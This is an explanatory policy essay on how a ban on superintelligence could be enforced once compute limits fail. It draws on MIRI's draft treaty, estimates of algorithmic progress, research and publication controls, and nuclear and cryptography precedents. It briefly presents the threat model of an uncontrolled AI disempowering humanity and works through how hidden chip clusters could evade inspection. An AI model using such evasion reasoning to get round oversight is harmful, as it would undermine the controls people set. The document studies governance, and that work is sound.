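# Enforcing a ban on superintelligence when limits on computing power no longer work

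## What is a compute limit, and when does it stop working?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies say they aim to. A growing number of researchers and politicians want governments to forbid it, at least until someone can show how to build it safely. Most of their proposals rely on limiting computing power, or *compute*. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, so a government that controls the chips can largely control the training. But the compute needed to reach any given level of ability keeps falling, so a legal limit could fail to prevent ASI even if every inspected data centre obeyed it.

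The case for a ban rests mostly on the fear of losing control of AI. An automated process produces modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers how a system will behave in circumstances unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system far more capable than humans, with goals nobody chose, could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly cause its extinction. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures how worried researchers are and is weak evidence of how large the danger is, but the argument for a ban requires only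 that the danger be real and the harm irreversible.

### Who is calling for a ban

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. ControlAI has since taken the idea to legislators.

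On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons, drafted by ControlAI, that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government backing, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Burnham has moved towards regulation instead. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on it in November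 2027 (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). His four proposed guardrails concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and do not include a prohibition.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the training of advanced systems until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Both versions were in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence".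 Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported the remark and said he did not appear to know that the word has a technical meaning. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, and one of the bill's sponsors asked her party to take it up on the first day of the new session. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again in January 2027, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

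The American pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure that the new department would adjust each year. So even legislators who want to ban systems based on what they can do use compute when they need a limit that an inspector can check.

### Why compute is the input that governments can reach

Developers can make an AI system more capable in three ways. They can use more compute to train it, by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. They can improve the algorithms, meaning the system's design and its training procedure. Or they can train it on more or better data. Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Better algorithms and better data both let developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so much of the literature groups them together as "algorithmic progress".

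Anyone who has an algorithm can copy it freely, but the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the largest data centres are also hard to hide from inspectors. They hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each drawing about as much power as an average American home, and they need transmission lines and heavy cooling, so satellites can find them. Putting one inside a mountain would not help much. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, the American military bunker in Colorado, could probably power around 10,000 advanced chips from its diesel generators, but keeping them running would take about one tanker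 truck of fuel a day.

All of this holds only while dangerous training needs a large data centre.

### A worked example of a compute-based ban

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates halting progress towards superintelligence. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed proposal for a ban of this kind. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it relies mainly on three numbers.

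Under the draft, no one may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs prior approval, and inspectors monitor it. Anyone who owns a connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was common in data centres from 2023 to 2025, and a set of newer chips counts as the number of H100s needed to match its speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

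The upper threshold is strict by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below these models because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They would have preferred to limit a system's capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict those before training.

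The chip limit restricts how quickly someone with uninspected chips could reach the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision number format (8 bits per number). Sixteen of them, at a realistic but optimistic 50% of their top speed, perform about 1.6×10¹⁶. At that rate, a hobbyist or small laboratory could reach 10²² FLOP, where the monitored band begins, in 7.3 days, but would need to run the chips day and night for two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the prohibited band begins.

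### When a compute limit binds

A compute limit *binds* while building superintelligence takes more compute than a violator can use without being detected. Let R be the training compute that superintelligence requires with the best methods the violator has. Let V be the most compute the violator could put into one training run without detection, which is the number of hidden chips multiplied by their effective speed and the length of the run. The limit binds as long as R is greater than V.

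This definition does not include the legal threshold. Lowering the threshold changes nothing unless inspectors also get better at finding chips, because V falls only if they do. The definition also does not cover open defiance. If a state builds an enormous data centre in full view, the limit has served its purpose by exposing the project, and the remaining problem is enforcement.

Suppose that superintelligence would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose too that V is 10²⁴ FLOP, the output of 16 uninspected chips over two years. R is then 10,000 times V. If R falls by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches V after ln(10,000) ÷ ln(*g*) years. That is 8.4 years if R falls threefold a year, 5.1 years if it falls sixfold, and about 2.2 years if it falls sixtyfold. A violator who started when R reached V would need two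 more years to finish the run.

These three rates do not deserve equal weight. The threefold rate is an estimate of past progress. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published it in 2024 after comparing language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Using that interval in the example gives a range of 5.5 to 15.5 years. The study measured performance as accuracy at predicting text, which is different from the ability to do research or run a company.

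The sixfold and sixtyfold rates come from estimates that Epoch and MIRI published in December 2025. The tenfold gap between them shows how unsettled the question is. The rate is hard to estimate partly because it is hard to decide when two models are equally capable. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which makes the small model appear to need little compute if the compute used for the large one isn't counted. All of these rates describe how fast developers catch up with abilities that a bigger system already has. Nobody knows whether the compute needed for an ability that no system has reached falls at the same speed.

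Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress gives inspectors time to notice that the limit is weakening, but a jump that large might not.

Better chips also make the problem worse. Because the draft counts in H100-equivalents, a faster chip does not let anyone legally hold more computing power. But it does make an illegal cluster smaller, cheaper and less power-intensive, so V rises for a violator with a fixed budget. If chips double their operations per dollar every two years, roughly the recent pace, the 8.4 years shrink to 6.4.

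The assumption about V matters even more, because a private person might keep 16 chips in a back room, but a government could hide far more. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre of 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They say it is unclear how easy it would be to find one of 1,000. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices and perform about 6×10²⁵ FLOP in two years. The table shows how long a limit would keep working under each assumption.

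| Yearly fall in the compute required | 16 hidden chips | 16 hidden chips at first, then more per dollar as chips improve | 1,000 hidden chips, no better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.4 years | 6.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 6x | 5.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 60x | 2.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |

The date depends less on the starting figure of 10²⁸ than on the rate. If superintelligence needed ten times as much compute, the date would be about two years later at the threefold rate and seven months later at the sixtyfold rate. An error in the rate can change the time until that date by a factor of several.

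The draft would allow the authorities to tighten the chip limit each year, and its authors already contemplate lowering it to 8 H100-equivalents. But to keep AI below the same level of ability, the limit has to shrink as fast as the computing power needed to reach that level. If that requirement falls threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to one H100 in about two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer one to two years after that. Inspectors would then have to watch household machines, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could do and would not want done.

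### How low could the requirement go?

The calculation assumes that the requirement can keep falling until it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. It might level off well before that. The main reason to doubt that it will is that the human brain seems to achieve its intelligence with a fairly modest amount of computation.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of estimating this. One counts synapses and the signals that cross them. Another takes a part of the brain whose function engineers can reproduce, such as the retina, and scales up from the computation they need to do so. Most of his estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. A person has lived for a billion seconds by about age 30, so matching the brain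 over that time would take between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP in total, with 10²⁴ in the middle.

The draft's threshold for prohibited training is in the middle of that range, and 16 H100s could do the amount of computation at the bottom of it in a week. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, it could be trained to roughly human ability on hardware that would not be inspected under the draft.

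There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this. The range spans a factor of 10,000, and Carlsmith did not rule out values far above it. Evolution also shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and one can argue that the computation this took should be counted too. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, put it at around 10⁴¹ FLOP in a 2020 draft report, an amount no one could assemble, secretly or openly. Finally, a system as capable as one human is not yet a superintelligence.

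Engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search, so the objection from evolution is weaker than it looks. They start from methods that already work and can look for better ones directly. The brain shows that a learning process using about this much computation is physically possible, but not how to build one or how long the discovery would take. The timing depends on whether people keep looking, which is why MIRI's draft would restrict certain AI research as well as chips.

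## Which research would have to stop, and would stopping it slow progress?

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds of work. The first is better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically lower R, the compute that superintelligence requires. The other three would raise V, the most compute a violator can use unseen. They are new ways of manufacturing AI chips, new designs for faster or more efficient chips, and decentralised training, which would let someone spread one large run over many small clusters that inspectors never visit.

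The article is not limited to machine learning. A narrower ban might push researchers towards other routes to AI, so the notes to the draft leave room to add brain-inspired systems, evolutionary methods and older approaches based on hand-written rules. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities.

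A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research, but their government would have to monitor it and give the division access to it. Nobody could do "prohibited" research, or help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover so many kinds of help because a company in one country might hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

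The division could also propose changes to which research is restricted. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately restrict more research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council. If a new method gave one of them an advantage, that government could use its veto to keep the method legal.

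Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they would do it because steady progress and sudden jumps like the transformer would both undermine a limit on compute. They also worry that some approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's systems, could succeed with far less compute. A ban can slow steady progress by driving away most of the thousands of people who make small improvements. But a sudden jump or a new approach might come from a handful of people, and a ban that stops nearly everyone could still miss them.

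### How much compute does it take to find a better method?

Past researchers mostly did not need large clusters to find new methods. If researchers did need them, a limit on chips would hold back research without any further law. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, checked the paper that introduced each one. Where the papers gave enough detail, he added up the compute for every training run they reported and estimated the speed of the hardware.

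Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations on hardware no faster than 8 H100s. A cap on total operations at around 10²¹ FLOP, the level of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, would also have ruled out only about half. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves uninspected could perform that many operations in 17 hours. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used eight older Nvidia chips and about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, and 16 H100s could repeat them all in about 40 minutes.

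Some of these figures understate the whole effort because they leave out failed experiments, later tests of whether a method still helps in larger models, and whatever companies keep secret. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small systems. DeepSeek's record gives this some support, although some people doubt the numbers the company reported. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model after training for less than a tenth as many chip-hours on inferior chips, while American export controls restricted what DeepSeek could buy.

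Experiments are also getting bigger. Barnett found that the compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no training to test. If that continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years on 16 H100s. A chip limit would then slow this kind of research a good deal. But researchers ran larger experiments partly because they had larger clusters, so the trend does not show that larger experiments were necessary.

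### Do the biggest gains depend on scale?

Half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute particular improvements save and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, together reduced the compute needed about eightfold. Including other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold saving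 between 2012 and 2023.

Size seems to explain much of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for training compute in 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total reduction the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

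The extrapolation is long because the largest model tested had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so a small error in the slope changes the result considerably. The experiments did not include better data or any methods introduced after 2023, and someone might find a way to train LSTMs that narrows the gap.

If better algorithms help more in larger training runs, a compute limit gives some protection against them, because a violator with few chips would gain less from a discovery than a large company would. Researchers might also overlook a method whose benefit appears only in runs larger than the limit allows.

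How much protection this gives depends on how low the chip limit is. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.3×10²² FLOP, the amount at which the 352-fold saving applies, in about nine days. Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that the transformer already reduced the computing power needed about 77-fold at the training budgets of 2017, so researchers could notice the saving without a giant cluster. The draft's chip limit is low compared with a data centre, but it allows more computing power than the experiments that produced the transformer used. The advantage of scale may also not matter much over a long enough period. In the model of *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), developers with small budgets eventually catch up even if those with larger budgets gain more from each improvement, unless the progress that everyone shares stops completely.

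### Can more researchers make up for missing chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and chips is above 1, a project with few chips can largely make up for the shortage by hiring more researchers. If it is near 0, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing as chips became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. Counting research compute directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means people could replace chips easily. When they instead assumed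 that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to about 0, which means people could hardly replace chips at all. The data can't show which estimate is right. They include only 27 yearly observations, and for lack of anything better, the calculation assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

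Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives reasons to think that chips matter less. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near full size, yet algorithms do not appear to have improved more slowly. Researchers can often learn from smaller tests, and they have several routes to better AI, so progress could continue if just one of those routes needs little compute. Davidson was writing about research done by AI systems, and he calls his conclusions tentative. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count the dependence of algorithmic progress on growing compute so far as evidence for the other side. Compute grew throughout the period, so nobody has seen what happens to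 research when that growth stops.

This uncertainty matters most while superintelligence still needs a large data centre. Even if near-full-size experiments are essential, they need less computing power as R falls. When R has just reached V, the final training run would occupy every hidden chip for two years and leave none for experiments. When R has fallen to a tenth of V, the same chips could finish a full-size run in about ten weeks, leaving the rest of the two years for experiments. A shortage of chips therefore stops holding researchers back at about the time that small clusters become dangerous.

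Once limits on computing power no longer work, inspectors could not make up for the loss by searching harder for hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a cluster of 8 H100s as effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The ban would then have to apply to people rather than hardware.

### How far would effort fall, and would progress fall with it?

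Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce the total effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He reasons that people and companies usually obey the law, that prison is a serious threat, that the work would carry a stigma, and that investors would leave. The point about investors is probably the strongest, because companies now spend billions on this research in the open and could not do so if it were illegal. *Why a research ban?*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more optimistic guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations.

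Both depend on how people respond to the threat of punishment, but a government running a secret project can promise its scientists immunity. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000. Between 1% and 10% of that is 50 to 500 people. For comparison, the paper describing DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. The people who carried on might achieve little if they worked alone in their spare time, but they could match a leading laboratory in talent if one state employed them all in the same building.

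Progress would also fall by less than effort, because many teams working on the same problem duplicate one another's work. Losing half of them would remove less than half of the results. Economists often write the speed of progress as proportional to effort raised to a power λ, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and progress falls as much as effort. Nobody knows the value of λ for AI research, so the table uses 1 and, as an illustration, 0.5. It applies them to the earlier example in which R starts at 10,000 times V and falls threefold a year, with 16 hidden chips that do not improve.

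| Effort that remains | Speed of progress if λ = 1 | Years until R reaches V | Speed of progress if λ = 0.5 | Years until R reaches V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8.4 | 100% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 84 | 32% | 27 |
| 1% | 1% | about 840 | 10% | 84 |

Even in the least favourable of the reduced cases, work that would have taken eight years takes 27. The true delay could be longer, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, and a small underground community could not provide that. The delay could also be much shorter, because the people who carried on might be unusually able, would start with everything already published, and could use AI systems for some of the work.

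A single discovery could also undo much of the delay. If a ban slowed research to a tenth of its usual speed, a discovery that saved as much computing power as the transformer did would equal 18 years of ordinary progress at that slower pace. A ban makes such a discovery less likely because fewer people would be looking for one, but it would not reduce how much computing power the discovery saves.

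### Three hard cases

Officials must define dangerous research before they can drive people away from it. Suppose a hospital team invents a faster optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The team wants to use it to train models that read medical scans, and the draft encourages medical research. But an optimiser that speeds up one kind of neural network often speeds up others, and the draft lists optimisers among the methods used to create frontier models.

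Under Article VIII, whether the research is controlled depends on what it would do for general-purpose AI, not on the team's purpose. The small size of the improvement would not settle the question either, because five 20% savings in compute, if they combined fully, would cut the requirement by two-thirds, about as much as a year of ordinary progress. The division would probably class the work as controlled and let the hospital use the optimiser under supervision. Even supervised use could expose the method, because the draft allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. Approving the optimiser for large medical models would show anyone who saw the list that it was worth copying.

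Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, is harder to restrict because the ban depends on it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. If an interpretability team discovered why models fail to learn a certain skill, the finding could help inspectors recognise a dangerous model, but also help developers train better models.

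Nobody could have classified that project correctly when it began. The draft would have each country set up secure arrangements for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. But a team that expects a report to end its project has a good reason to keep quiet. Officials would have to promise that nobody would lose their funding or career for reporting honestly, and keep that promise even when the discovery was alarming.

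A neuroscientist could work out how the brain learns from a few examples without ever having trained an AI system. The notes to the draft mention connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, as a field that the agreement might restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Restricting it early would hold back work on brain disease because of a link to superintelligence that might never appear. If officials waited until someone saw the link, a journal might already have published the result. It would make more sense to allow the neuroscience and prohibit turning its findings into training methods. But Scher and colleagues accept that such work might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

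The boundary would also have to widen over time. Officials can ignore a method that saves 20% while R is a thousand times V, but when R is only slightly larger than V, the same saving could be all a violator needs. Officials would have to restrict more ordinary computer science each year, and each new rule would cover more people who had no interest in building a superintelligence.

### What happened when biologists stopped

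Biologists have agreed to stop some kinds of research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their colleagues did so. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Scher and colleagues, who cite the meeting as a precedent, note that it kept some prohibitions, including one on cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The American National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared.

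The pause held for seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the request specified which ones to postpone, and everyone expected to resume. The restrictions later loosened because scientists could do the work in sealed laboratories and see whether anything went wrong. People who want to ban superintelligence think no laboratory could safely contain it, so they are asking researchers to stop for decades without that reassurance. They are also making the request after an industry has formed, whereas Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended.

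Mirror life is a closer parallel, because its critics want nobody to create it even under containment. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence of safety emerged, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

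Biologists could agree not to make mirror bacteria without giving up much. The scientists who recommended this thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and no large industry depended on making them. Their recommendation also left scientists free to make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, and ruled out only making a living organism. A similar rule for AI would allow work on training methods and forbid only the finished superintelligence. But anyone with the right method and enough hidden chips would then need only one more training run to build it.

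## Can controls on publication keep dangerous methods from spreading?

Anyone who attempts that last training run must first discover the method or learn it from someone else. A ban on research makes discovery less likely. A control on publication matters only after someone has discovered the method, when it might keep others from learning it. R depends on which methods a violator knows, so a laboratory that cuts the requirement tenfold and tells nobody lowers R only for itself.

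Secrecy cannot bring R back up. Millions of computers around the world hold copies of the papers on the transformer and DeepSeek-V3, along with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government could order the official copies taken down, but the main effect would be to show people which papers to read. At best, controls on publication keep R at the level public methods have already reached, until outsiders rediscover what insiders are hiding and R starts falling again.

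### What the law can do

Ordinarily, a government document becomes classified when an official decides that it should be secret. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information is secret by default if it falls within a field that Congress defined, which included the manufacture of atomic weapons and the production of fissile material. The Act calls this information Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides to release it, so lawyers call it "born secret". On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books holds Restricted Data, even if no official has ever seen it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but kept the category. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can go to prison,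 and the government can ask a court to forbid publication in advance.

A born-secret rule for AI would cover a new method before any official had heard of it. But it would depend on a definition that researchers could apply to their own work. Bomb designs have few uses apart from bombs, whereas AI methods have many, so a hospital team could write an optimiser that was immediately a state secret without realising it.

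Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order normally lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor can claim compensation, and risks up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. More than 5,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years, some of them on inventions that received no public money. But the system depends on inventors applying for patents, so it can't stop an AI researcher from posting a new method online before she applies.

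Governments can also require review before publication, usually through a contract. CIA officers, for example, agree to submit their writing for approval even after they leave the agency. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A government could attach the same condition to research grants or to jobs at inspected data centres, but it would bind only the people who signed.

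Review can also come too late. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave some details out of two papers on experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. One of the scientists had already described his results at a conference. The board changed its mind after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers in 2012.

### How earlier attempts fared

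In February 1939, weeks after physicists learned that uranium atoms could be split, Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to keep quiet about whether splitting an atom released spare neutrons, which could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay his results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, partly because American groups were not keeping quiet either. In April the group reported in *Nature* that each split atom released more than three neutrons. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the prospect of a new explosive.

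The next attempt to control publication went better. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards discovering plutonium, and British physicists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journals to send sensitive papers to a committee, which decided what to hold back. Authors kept their original submission dates, so they could claim credit after the war. The papers on the discovery of plutonium did not appear until 1946.

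Szilard and Fermi also withheld their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this set them back. But the halt in publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading Western specialists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

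Breit's committee had to watch only a few dozen physicists and a handful of journals, and most of the scientists involved feared a German bomb. AI research would be harder to screen. NeurIPS, one of several large AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025, and AI researchers routinely post their papers online before any editor sees them. Breit's handling of credit is the lesson that carries over best, because scientists were more willing to give up publication when they could still get credit for discovering something first.

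The born-secret rule had its main test in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and factory tours. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that Morland had produced Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only curtail the magazine's right to publish.

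While *The Progressive* was appealing, its defense team discovered that a government library had left a report on hydrogen bombs on its open shelves. Then, in September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information as the magazine's article. The government dropped the case the next day, ending an injunction that had kept the magazine from publishing the article for six months, and *The Progressive* ran it in November. The appeals court never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech, and no higher court has done so since. A government that applied the rule to AI would have only this abandoned case to draw on.

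Cryptography is closer to AI, because its secrets are also mathematics and code. Until 1996, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Sending it abroad required a licence, and officials held that posting it on the internet could count as doing so. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The rules did not stop the export of books, so anyone abroad could scan the pages and run the program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was a form of speech, and at the end of that year President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to looser civilian rules, which the government relaxed further in 2000.

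The export rules had some effect. Large companies obeyed them and sold weakened versions of their products overseas for years. These companies were the easiest to control because they had customers and assets to lose. Controls on AI publication would probably also work better on large companies than on people with less to lose.

Even perfect secrecy may not gain much time. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a practical form of it in 1973. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT found the same method on their own in 1977, so the secrecy delayed the rest of the world by only about four years.

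AI has a faster example. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems in long chains of reasoning, but did not publish its training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable abilities, along with a paper explaining how it was trained. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. But the release of o1 had already shown competitors that the approach worked.

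### Is the knowledge in papers or in people?

Secrecy works much better if a paper leaves out most of what its readers need. In 1964, the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California began an experiment to find out whether a country with no access to secret information could design an atomic bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, says the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could reveal whether they were on the right track.

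The Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, took about three person-years of work. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over a simpler uranium design, partly because they found it more interesting. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

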